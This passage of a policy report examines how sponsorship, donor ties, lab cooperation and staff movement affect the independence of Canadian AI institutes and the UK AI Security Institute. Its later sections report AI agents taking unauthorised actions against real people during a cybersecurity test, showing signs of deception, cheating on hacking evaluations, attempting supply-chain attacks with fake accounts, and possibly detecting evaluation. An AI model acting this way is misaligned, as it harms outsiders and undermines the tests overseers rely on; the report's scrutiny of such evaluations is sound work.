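| 2025 | 36.9 | 9.1 | 25% |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 are Balakrishnan's, and the others are from Vector's audited accounts.

The 52% industry share is misleading because Vector counts a restricted grant as income only when it spends the money, but counts unrestricted money as soon as it is due. According to Vector Institute's *Financial Statements* for the year to March 2018, it had received C$40.3 million in restricted grants by then but had counted only C$4.8 million as income. Including all the money received lowers the industry share to about 15%. The 25% for 2025 is more reliable, because by then Vector had few unspent grants left.

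Vector Institute's *2024-25 Financials* suggest that sponsors would struggle to threaten the institute by leaving. Vector ran a deficit of C$5.9 million that year, which would have been C$15.0 million without its sponsors. But it had C$48.4 million in unrestricted net assets, of which about C$5.5 million was tied up in equipment and other capital assets. The rest would have covered the larger deficit for nearly three years, even if Vector had cut nothing, compared with ten months for the Alan Turing Institute. Vector could also have saved money by closing its industry innovation programme, which cost C$5.3 million and mainly serves the sponsors.

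The sponsors may even have made Vector more independent of government. Vector Institute's *Financial Statements* (2020) shows that companies gave it C$29.0 million in its first three years, and that it had built up reserves of C$29.1 million by March 2020. In effect, grants covered its spending and it saved as much as its sponsors gave. This was prudent, as Ontario cut its support in 2019. An institute with 29 sponsors and several years of savings is harder for a minister to pressure than one that depends on a single grant.

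Google and NVIDIA have less leverage over Vector than their place at the top of the sponsor list suggests. If they still pay the 2017 Platinum rate, spread over ten years, they together give C$1 million a year, under 3% of Vector's income. Google also hires Vector's graduates and gives research awards to its professors, so Google's interest in the institute's goodwill may be worth more to Vector than the fee.

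### What the money buys

Sponsors mainly get access to potential hires. Vector runs a job board, with some postings open only to partners, and a database of candidates it has already screened (Vector Institute's *Hire AI Talent*). At its annual career fair, students meet companies such as Loblaw and TD. In 2025-26 Vector began helping sponsors recruit senior specialists, and in the first year it filled 38% of the posts they brought.

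Sponsors also get training and advice. Vector trained 5,343 people from industry in 2025-26 and worked with sponsors on 17 joint projects. Companies can consult researchers privately about particular problems. Balakrishnan reports 32 such meetings in the year to March 2022. One client, which Vector would not name, was a global consulting firm building chatbots. Vector also plans a licensing system that would give partners early access to new models and techniques, according to its *Advancing Canada’s Remarkable Lead in AI*.

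One benefit to sponsors is contact with policymakers. Vector Institute's *AI’s possibilities, potential and applications are evolving rapidly* describes joint projects that bring together large companies, start-ups, researchers and policymakers. A bank that joins one may work on a problem alongside officials who write rules for banks. This gives the bank an opportunity to influence policy, though there is no public record of a rule that changed as a result.

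The best-known complaint about the sponsors is that they get too much of Canada's research. Jim Hinton, an intellectual property lawyer who is not related to Geoffrey Hinton, called Vector "a Canadian-funded skunkworks" (a private research workshop) for foreign companies such as Google and NVIDIA. Vector replied that sponsors get no rights to the intellectual property it creates, and that it had never had sponsorship agreements with many of the companies he named. This is a good answer on ownership, but a company can benefit from a professor's ideas without owning them, by talking to the professor or hiring the professor's students.

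### What a company that uses AI wants

Twenty-seven of the 29 paying sponsors mainly use AI, invest in it or advise other users. This matters because users and frontier labs want different things from Parliament.

A bank that uses a model to assess loan applications has to explain its refusals to customers and regulators. It wants trained staff, reliable software and rules it can follow without a large legal team. If Parliament made Google test whether its models could help people make biological weapons before releasing them, Google would bear most of the cost and the bank would get a safer product. The bank might object if the tests delayed a model it needed, or if a badly drafted bill put the same duties on everyone who uses AI. But the bank has no obvious reason to want legislators to believe catastrophic risk is imaginary. A frontier lab might, because strict rules on catastrophic risk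 could stop it from releasing its main product.

Most of Vector's sponsors therefore push it towards adoption and workable compliance. Consulting firms have a further interest, because they can charge clients for help with both. An institute under this pressure could leave catastrophic risk out of its advice without ever arguing against it, as could a director worried about a government grant.

Vector's spending has moved in the direction its sponsors would like. In the year to March 2019, industry training, technology adoption and business acceleration made up 26% of its spending. By 2024-25, technology adoption and business acceleration made up 36%, although Vector had changed some of its categories by then. The shift cannot be attributed to the sponsors alone, because the federal government was also paying Vector C$5 million a year for commercialisation, and it is impossible to tell from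 the accounts which funder was responsible.

Sponsors have not stopped the Vector Institute's researchers from working on safety, which is good evidence against simple capture. Geoffrey Hinton, Vector's most famous co-founder, has warned publicly since 2023 that AI could wipe out humanity, and Google is still a Platinum sponsor. Nine members of Vector's community have joined the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. In 2024, Vector also worked with UK AISI on Inspect Evals, a public collection of safety tests.

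### Mila's closer partnerships

Mila works with companies on research, training and recruitment. It reports having more than 100 industry partners, including over 20 of its own start-ups, and says industry partners co-wrote a third of the more than 2,000 scientific articles its researchers have published since 2018. Partners can recruit from about 900 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers and work with professors on projects that Mila describes as "grounded in open science".

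A company whose employee co-authors a paper with a professor helps choose the research question, whereas a sponsor that pays Vector for a training course has little say over what a professor studies next. By this measure, industry is probably more involved in research at Mila than at Vector, whatever its share of Mila's budget. However, the one-third figure does not separate papers on, say, drug discovery from papers on the safety of a partner's own models, and it also depends on how Mila counts professors who hold company posts.

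Google gave Amii $5 million to develop AI teaching materials with a consortium of 25 colleges and universities, which expected to reach 125,000 students (Goodmans' *Google Grants Amii $5 million to Develop Post-Secondary AI Curricula*). The gift is as large as a Platinum sponsor's ten-year commitment to Vector. It could affect how these students first learn about AI, including how much they hear about its dangers, though Amii and its partners were to decide the content.

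### Does funding change research?

Medicine has the best measurements of how sponsorship relates to research findings, because researchers have run thousands of trials on similar questions with different funders. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in every 100 studies with other funding reported that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would do so.

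The usual checks on trial quality did not explain the gap, so a reader who relied on them alone would miss it. A company can run a trial carefully and still get a favorable result, for instance by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or it can leave a disappointing trial unpublished. The review could not prove that sponsorship caused the difference, since companies may also choose more promising products to test.

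The closest equivalent in AI to a drug company paying for a trial of its own drug is a lab paying for a test of its own model; a bank paying for a training course is a much weaker parallel. Vector came closer to the medical case with its State of Evaluation study, which tested 11 leading models, including some from its sponsors Google and Cohere, on 16 benchmarks. Vector published the code and results, so anyone who suspects favouritism can rerun the tests, which most drug companies make harder to do.

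A bigger concern for the institutes is that funding may change which questions researchers ask. Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of this in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (2018). Nineteen compared the topics that different sponsors funded and showed that industry tended to favour research on things it could sell. This finding, mostly from health research, applies to Vector more readily than the one about trial results. Even if every paper from an institute were accurate, legislators could still lack answers to questions that no sponsor wanted to fund.

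The evidence for AI itself is thinner. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched public information on computer science professors at the University of Toronto, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of the AI professors whose funding they could identify had received money from large technology companies.

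The study shows that such money is common at four elite universities, one of which supplies many of Vector's researchers. It does not show that the money changed anyone's conclusions, because the two researchers did not compare the work of funded and unfunded professors. Companies may also choose professors who already agree with them, and professors who disclose their funding may differ from those who don't.

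The institutes' reported sponsorship income does not include money that companies give directly to professors. Vector's list of honours for 2025-26 includes research awards to one professor, Xiaoxiao Li, from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. These are ordinary awards that many good researchers win, but a legislator who looked only at Vector's accounts would underestimate how much the labs pay its academics.

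Maxime Colleret and Yves Gingras mapped Quebec's AI sector in *L'intelligence artificielle au Québec* (2020) and called it a tightly knit network in the subtitle. They found that a small group of people held positions across research centres, companies and public bodies, which makes it easy for a company to reach a minister through an academic. But almost any new field in one city would look like this at first, because it would have few experts. A map of who knows whom also cannot show what they asked each other for.

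Ana Brandusescu traced public AI funding in *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Funding in Canada* (2021), a McGill University report, and argued that the money was serving private interests and that governments should be more open about who benefits. The report is useful on where funding went and how little the public could find out about it. It is weaker evidence on whether funding biased research, because a grant can help a company without biasing any scientist.

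The institutes reply that sponsors do not choose research topics. This is mostly convincing for Vector's professors, because universities employ them and federal chairs pay for much of their work. Balakrishnan describes Clark as looking for backers who would pay for computers and student stipends without stifling creative research. However, Vector's written promise about its sponsorship agreements is that sponsors get no intellectual property, not that they have no say over topics. The reply is also less convincing for the institute's own engineers, because their job includes joint projects with sponsors, and a sponsor has a say in a project it helps to run.

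At present, outsiders have to guess from totals whether an institute's sponsored work differs from the rest. They could check this if the institute published a list of its projects, with the funder of each and the person who proposed the topic.

### LawZero and the donors who worry about catastrophe

Philanthropists have funded the kind of research that Vector's sponsors have little reason to fund. In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder, launched LawZero, a non-profit that does technical AI safety research. It began with about US$30 million (C$41 million) in donations, roughly what Vector's 24 founding sponsors had promised over five years.

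LawZero's main project, which Bengio calls Scientist AI, is a system that would estimate how likely claims are to be true, including the claim that a proposed action would cause harm. Another system could then refuse to carry out any action judged too likely to cause harm. Unlike the agents most labs are building, which pursue goals by taking actions, Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. The hope is that it would therefore have no reason to deceive the people relying on it.

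The first donors included the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. None of them was buying access to students, but philanthropic donors have their own leanings. The Future of Life Institute, for example, campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Such a donor presumably hopes for research that takes catastrophic risk seriously, and may be slow to fund someone who thinks the risk is exaggerated.

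LawZero's donors also have ties to Anthropic, a frontier lab. Tallinn, who helped to create Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive behind Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round. There is no sign that any of them has used a donation to LawZero to help Anthropic, and it isn't clear how they would. Still, LawZero cannot offer legislators a view of AI safety that is entirely free of financial links to a frontier lab.

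Funding explains more than legal form does about why Bengio needed a new organisation, LawZero. Its founding announcement said that its non-profit structure would insulate it from market and government pressures, but Mila is also a non-profit, so legal form cannot be the whole explanation. Mila has over 100 industry partners and government grants with economic targets, while LawZero could start with a single research goal and donors who shared it.

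Mila probably tolerated research on loss of control and even welcomed it, but was not built to make it the main priority. LawZero started inside Mila, which helped set it up, and Bengio stayed on at Mila as an adviser after stepping down as scientific director later in 2025. A separate organisation can hire engineers and raise donations more easily than a large institute with university partners.

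If more safety research moves to organisations that depend on donors, the national institutes will have less of it to offer. Governments that consult Mila or Vector by habit could then hear mostly about talent and adoption, and would have to seek out safety researchers separately. A scientist as famous as Bengio will get a hearing anyway, but a lesser-known researcher at a small non-profit might not.

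### The Alignment Project

Britain's Alignment Project combines public, philanthropic and corporate money. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 to fund research on how to make AI systems act as people intend, which is one defence against loss of control. Its launch partners included UKRI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR from the public sector, Schmidt Sciences from philanthropy, and the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million the programme then had to distribute.

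Two frontier labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, are helping to pay for a public research programme on loss of control over AI, a risk that their own products may create. They have far more at stake in the results than Canadian Tire has in Vector's. Yet one would expect a self-interested lab to keep quiet about this danger. A lab might fund the research because its staff are worried, because safer models are easier to sell, or because funding it looks good.

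Lab funding more plausibly distorts the choice of remedies. Labs gain from research on how to build powerful AI safely, because they can use the results, but gain much less from research on how a government could detect a forbidden training run or when it should order a lab to stop. A fund for alignment research will mostly support research on building AI safely, however honestly it picks its projects. OpenAI said that its grant would not influence the selection and would pay for more of the projects that experts had already approved. This is a sensible safeguard against favouritism, but it cannot widen the range of topics the fund covers.

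The Alignment Project came up in Parliament in February 2026, when a member asked what mechanisms existed to coordinate preparation across government for a loss of control over AI. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied by describing UK AISI's research and called the project "a funding consortium distributing up to £27m for research projects" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). He did not name a mechanism for coordinating departments or mention that frontier labs were among the project's funders.

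## Access to unreleased models and what the labs can withhold

The British government pays all of UK AISI's running costs, but no budget can guarantee the access to unreleased models that the institute needs most. Those models are on their developers' computers, and the developers decide whether to let the institute test them.

The institute can test a model without the lab's help once it is on sale, because anyone can pay to use it. By then, though, criminals can use it too. Pre-deployment access, permission for an outside body to test a model before the company releases it, gives the lab a chance to fix flaws before anyone can exploit them. The labs also benefit because the institute's testers include people from the intelligence agencies, who know about threats that a company may not.

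### A test as an exchange

Labs and officials disagreed from the start about what labs should hand over. *Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model and study its inner workings. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that British officials asked for the weights in 2023 and the labs refused. The weights were the labs' most valuable property, and giving them to one government would have encouraged others to ask. The officials dropped the request when they realized they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, said the institute would ask again "more intensely" if it ever needed the weights.

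UK AISI therefore had to connect to the labs' own computers, where their staff might be able to watch. Some researchers worried that a lab that knew the tests could adjust its model to pass them. The two sides agreed that the labs would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers who they were. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models. They could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gives expert help with a harmless virus can probably do the same with a dangerous one.

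These terms hide the test from the company, but not necessarily from the model. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in April 2026 the institute put an AI agent in a sealed-off part of its research platform, and the agent identified both the institute and a member of its staff. A model that can identify its tester might behave better than it otherwise would.

The institute also runs some tests with safety filters turned off, to measure what a model could do for someone who got past them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute gets no information about how the labs build and train their leading models. Testers can therefore find that a model behaves dangerously without being able to determine why.

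The lab also controls how long evaluators have to test a model, because it picks the release date, and this can affect the result. Evaluators usually cap the computing power an AI agent can use on a task, and in summer 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that raising the cap changed how capable the agents appeared. A hurried test is therefore more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to find one that isn't there.

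After testing a model, the testers tell the lab what they found. Xander Davies, who leads the team that simulates attacks on models, told The New York Times that the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". The lab decides what to change and whether to delay the release. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the institute had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. This is the best official evidence that the exchange makes models safer, but he did not say how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many others the labs had not addressed.

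According to TIME, UK AISI often does not disclose its test results or whether the company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Security is a strong reason, because a detailed account of a flaw in a model's safeguards would help people exploit it. Intellectual property is a weaker reason to withhold a safety finding, since it mostly protects the company.

### What Parliament could find out

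The labs' first promise was vague. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". TIME reported that Sunak's staff were still trying to work out what that meant. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a larger group of companies agreed to work with governments on testing new models.

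In May 2024 the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access for pre-deployment tests. It called on the next government to name any that had refused and publish their reasons. The committee was relying on "suggestions", so its finding is weak evidence about any particular company. But six months after the summit, even the members of Parliament who scrutinise the institute could not establish which developers had kept the promise.

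Later figures left it unclear how often labs gave the institute early access. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the institute's tests in documents released with the models, while TIME learned of the Gemini test from three people who knew about it. In October 2025 Narayan told Parliament that the institute had tested over 30 models. That total combines tests before and after release, so it could include models from a lab that refused every request for early access.

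Google DeepMind had let UK AISI test Gemini 3 before release, and a member of Parliament then asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. On 14 January 2026, Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it had access to, because of "commercial and security sensitivities".

Security is a good reason to keep some test results secret, but it is hard to see how a list of cooperating companies would help an attacker. Withholding the list mainly protects any lab that refuses to cooperate. Embarrassment is one of the few penalties for refusing in a voluntary system, and the government had given it up. The policy is also uneven in practice, because labs that cooperate can say so themselves, and ministers sometimes name them.

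Narayan was more forthcoming seven months later, as AI minister. He told Paul Sandle of Reuters that the institute had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model developed by Western companies, and that the United States was the only other country with such access. He also said the government would consider regulation if voluntary testing stopped being enough to protect the public. To judge whether that point had come, a legislator would need to know which labs' models were the exceptions, how long testers usually had, and what they had asked for and not received.

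### What reaches the public

UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, is its fullest public account of its two years of private testing. It combines results from more than 30 models without naming them. Models completed about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024. AISI also ran simplified tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself to other computers, which are relevant to loss of control. Success rates on these tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

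The testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, but some were much harder to beat than others. Experts needed ten minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. This is useful to legislators because it suggests that companies can make their models much safer if they put in the effort. But the companies are not identified, so a committee would not know which one to summon about the weaker model.

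Institutes may be able to publish such figures only if they don't name the labs. A lab has less reason to object to a finding that nobody can trace to it. Trends across the industry matter more for most legislation than one company's score, but they are less useful for holding a company to its promises.

Since then, the institute has more often named the models it tests. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The New York Times reported that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and that it published its findings six days after the announcement. Members of Parliament could then read an independent assessment of a model that very few people in Britain were allowed to use.

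### The American agreements

US CAISI's access also began as an agreement with the companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let it test major new models before and after release. It worked closely with its British counterpart under an April 2024 agreement to test models jointly and share findings, staff and access to models. The two institutes published joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and o1 in December.

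The American institute has had far less money than UK AISI, with about US$10 million in 2026. Its advantage is that most of the leading labs are American companies and must obey American law. TIME noted in January 2025 that the US institute might be better placed than the British one to get access on its own, if necessary.

US CAISI still tests models, and in July 2026 it published a joint assessment with UK AISI of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But by then the White House had taken over some of the most important decisions about American models. Constantin (2026) reported the same month, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. US CAISI may well do some of the testing behind such decisions, but it doesn't control who else gets to see a model, which became important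 for Britain in September.

### The White House request

A warning had come in June, when the US government temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department was worried that people could bypass the models' safeguards, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, wrote that it was unclear on what terms Britain would have access to advanced AI. Narayan's remark to Reuters about Britain's unique access came in early August.

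On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations and did not submit it to UK AISI. Jones, following the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. UK AISI still had access to OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, which it tested that same week.

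A version of Mythos 5.1 was available to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests and the model's risks, explains that Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter safeguards. UK AISI could use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but the model's safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, two of the subjects the institute most needs to test. Anthropic did have some outside scrutiny from the American evaluation group METR, whose findings on the model's ability to speed up AI research agreed with the company's own.

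On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report the next day. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, not from US CAISI. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. A senior official told Politico that this was because "they're American companies", and that it had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

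That last claim is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless American agencies had already finished with it. The reports also differ on how far the request went. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) took the request to cover models the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and wrote that UK AISI would not get to test them. Politico, according to Stan's summary, described a delay until after an American review.

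On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, said that American developers could again give Britain early access to models without coming into conflict with the administration. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing the Telegraph, attributed the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan and said that it covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

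The two newspaper reports are 17 days apart, but the interruption may have lasted longer. For Anthropic's most powerful model, it had lasted 40 days when the Telegraph published its report. Butcher writes that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. If so, the White House must have acted more than three weeks before anyone reported it. Anthropic's mention of coordinating with the government makes this plausible, though the company could also have held the model back in anticipation of an order. The White House had cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June, so it may not have mattered much to the company whether it received an order or a request.

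The American government was understandably concerned that a model very good at finding software flaws could expose weaknesses in American networks, and it might reasonably have wanted to fix those before more people used the model. But giving UK AISI access would have added only modest risk, because the institute normally tests models without holding the weights. The delay also removed a second set of expert testers when their findings would have been most useful.

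In this episode, a foreign government intervened even though neither company had publicly fallen out with UK AISI, and Britain responded by lobbying that government. Better relations with the labs would not have fixed this weakness in Britain's position. Giving the institute legal powers of access, as has been proposed, would only partly fix it. Parliament can set conditions for companies that do business in Britain, but an American lab that received opposite instructions from the British and American governments would probably follow the American ones. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, belongs to an American company.

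British legislators learned about most of this from newspapers. When reporters asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". This was probably true, but a member of Parliament reading it would not have learned that the institute had been unable to test the company's strongest model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, did acknowledge the lack of access.

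### Does dependence soften the findings?

An institute that relies on companies' goodwill has a reason to go easy on them. Irving told TIME that UK AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the labs, and that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". Ministers also have reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it also announced that it would work with Anthropic on using AI in public services (Fortune, 2025).

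Even so, UK AISI has published several findings that are unwelcome to labs. A joint test with its American counterpart found that people could "routinely" get around Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

The most embarrassing case followed in August. On 28 July the institute had noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* called the behaviour a danger to outsiders and promised action. Scientific American's *AI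 agents went rogue again* adds that the institute saw signs of possible deception and had not expected anything so severe.

UK AISI was partly to blame. Its technical report listed five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute had disabled some of the labs' cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access, and it had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Publishing this counts in the institute's favour, but the case is an imperfect test of its independence because the incident had real victims outside the institute and would have been difficult to keep quiet.

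On 28 September, four days after Politico's story, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks tamper with software that the victims rely on. This was a better test because there were no outside victims this time, so nothing forced the institute to publish, and its future access to OpenAI's models was in doubt. On 23 October, less than two weeks after the news that access had returned, it published a further investigation of why Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack.

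Anthropic and the institute also disagreed publicly about why newer models had behaved better, although both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models might have been better trained, or they might have detected that they were being evaluated. The second explanation would make it much harder for a company to show that its models have improved.

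The White House's request is enough to explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Although the August disclosure came only weeks earlier, the decision was probably not punishment for it, since OpenAI also featured in the disclosure and still submitted Astra.

These cases show that an institute that depends on the labs can still publish bad news. They don't rule out that dependence influences what it publishes, because outsiders see only the reports that UK AISI chose to release and can't tell how many it toned down or dropped. Labs may also welcome some alarming reports. A finding that a model is very good at hacking can advertise the model, and Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the labs' products. Reports of weak safeguards or of models that disobey instructions are therefore better evidence of independence than reports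 of impressive abilities.

Defenders of the voluntary system argue that labs share more under it than they would if compelled. A company complying with a law can hand over the minimum, whereas engineers who see the testers as helpful colleagues may show them problems that lawmakers would not have thought to ask about. There is some support for this. In July 2026, UK AISI described its attempts to find weaknesses in the systems that frontier labs use to monitor their own AI internally, which goes well beyond testing a new model before launch. Davies said the companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

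The argument for relying on goodwill is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from people who work within the arrangement, and there is no comparable British institute with legal powers to compare it with. A country can also combine legal powers with goodwill. Bank supervisors hold frank private conversations with banks, which know that the supervisors could use their legal powers if the conversations stopped. The argument is weakest for any lab that has declined to cooperate, because there is no frank exchange with it to lose.

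Labs can take unwelcome evidence seriously. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Those disclosures probably included UK AISI's, so the institute probably helped to change Anthropic's assessment, but it did not get to test the new model before release.

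## Staff who move between labs, institutes and government

The labs do not tell UK AISI how they train their models, so the institute relies on employees who learned to train models elsewhere, often at the labs. Canada's research institutes and the ministers who write AI policy draw on the same small group of experts. Many of these people have worked for more than one of the parties that legislators would like to keep separate.

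The conflict of interest depends on the kind of tie. People who hold two posts at once have two employers to please, and may learn something in one job that is valuable in the other. People who move between employers may be lenient with a company that could hire them later, or take confidential knowledge with them. Scientists who sit on a government advisory body while receiving public grants are advising their own funder, and ministers can present the scientists' support as an outside endorsement.

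### Two posts at once in Canada

Dual posts have been common among the leaders of Canada's institutes from the start. Hinton worked part-time for Google from 2013 to 2023, so for his first six years as Vector's chief scientific adviser he also worked for one of its largest sponsors. Two of Vector's other co-founders ran company laboratories in Toronto while keeping their university posts. Raquel Urtasun took charge of Uber's self-driving research there in 2017, and Sanja Fidler began leading a laboratory for NVIDIA, another Platinum sponsor, in 2018.

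In 2017, two McGill University professors affiliated with Mila became heads of new company laboratories in Montreal, Joelle Pineau at Facebook (now Meta) and Doina Precup at DeepMind. Hugo Larochelle, who became Mila's scientific director in September 2025, previously ran Google's AI research group in the city. Richard Sutton of Amii led DeepMind's Edmonton office from 2017 until it closed in 2023.

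Letting professors take company salaries was a reasonable compromise for a Canadian government afraid of losing its scientists, because a professor paid by a company in Montreal can keep teaching students there instead of moving to California. The drawback is that some of the Canadians who know most about a lab's models may owe that lab confidentiality, and so could not tell a committee about an unreleased model.

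None of these appointments was secret, but a legislator might still miss them because committee witness lists tend to give one affiliation per person. When Bengio testified on AIDA in February 2024, for instance, the list in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #108 for Industry, Science and Technology* gave only his post at Mila. That was fair because he was there for Mila, but a list in the same format would also leave out a witness's second job at Google.

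### The ministry and the bill's champions

Nine days later, another witness objected to Bengio's links with the government. Jim Balsillie, who used to run the company behind the BlackBerry phone, had founded the Centre for Digital Rights, a campaign group. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 111* (2024), Balsillie said that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada was "in a conflict of interest situation" because it was promoting AIDA, a bill to limit the harms of AI, while also investing in AI and promoting it. He added that the ministry's money went to projects for "champions of AIDA such as Professor Bengio".

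Balsillie's objection to the ministry's two roles is strong, and it does not depend on Bengio. Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher at the University of Toronto, told the same meeting that the minister would appoint the commissioner responsible for AI and could dismiss them at will. The same minister would have been responsible for both the industry's growth and its regulator. Another witness on the bill called the arrangement "prone to regulatory capture", in evidence available on openparliament.ca. Balsillie wanted the commissioner to be an independent officer of Parliament.

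The argument that government ties shaped Bengio's support for the bill is weaker. Mila received federal money, and he had co-chaired the government's AI advisory council, but a scientist of his standing would have found other funders if he had opposed the bill. The Hill Times' *AI bill ‘democratically illegitimate’ and litigation ‘likely’ without proper consultations* reported that he broadly supported AIDA but wanted regulations to strengthen it and some provisions to apply as soon as it passed. He would probably have asked for less if he had mainly wanted to please the minister.

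The government's replies did not address this complaint. Ryan Turnbull, the minister's parliamentary secretary, responded later in the meeting to a separate complaint, that the ministry had not consulted enough people. He said it had held more than 300 meetings and consultations. François-Philippe Champagne, then the minister, told The Hill Times that he would keep listening to voices like Bengio's and that Canada needed a framework to build trust. A better answer would have been that a minister who refused advice from anyone with federal money would have had very few leading AI scientists left to ask.

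The hearing also covered whether a public appointment can be used to quiet a critic. Balsillie had chaired SDTC, a federal foundation that funded clean technology, while campaigning against surveillance by technology companies. Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, said that Leah Lawrence, who had led the foundation, had testified that the government asked her to see if Balsillie would stop speaking publicly, and that he later lost the chair. Balsillie replied that nobody had told him directly to stop, and that he first heard of the request from her testimony. This second-hand account concerns one case outside AI and does not establish why he lost the post, but a scientist on an advisory council might worry about similar pressure.

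### Who works at UK AISI

UK AISI openly recruits from the labs because it needs people who understand their models. According to The New York Times, it had roughly 100 employees in spring 2026, drawn from technology companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, and Adam Beaumont, its interim director that spring, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ. Christopher Summerfield, one of its research directors, is an Oxford professor who had also worked at DeepMind.

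Leung was also AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then the prime minister. Both jobs were in government, so no company stood to gain, but a senior official of the institute was advising the person with the most power over its budget.

The institute cannot match what the labs pay. Apart from senior leaders, its staff can earn up to £145,000 a year (about US$195,000), and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some staff described their time at the institute as a government "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave after a few years.

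A tester who hopes to work at OpenAI later has a reason to avoid antagonizing the company. But labs pay well for people who can find flaws in their models, so publishing a serious flaw may be the best way for a tester to get hired. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

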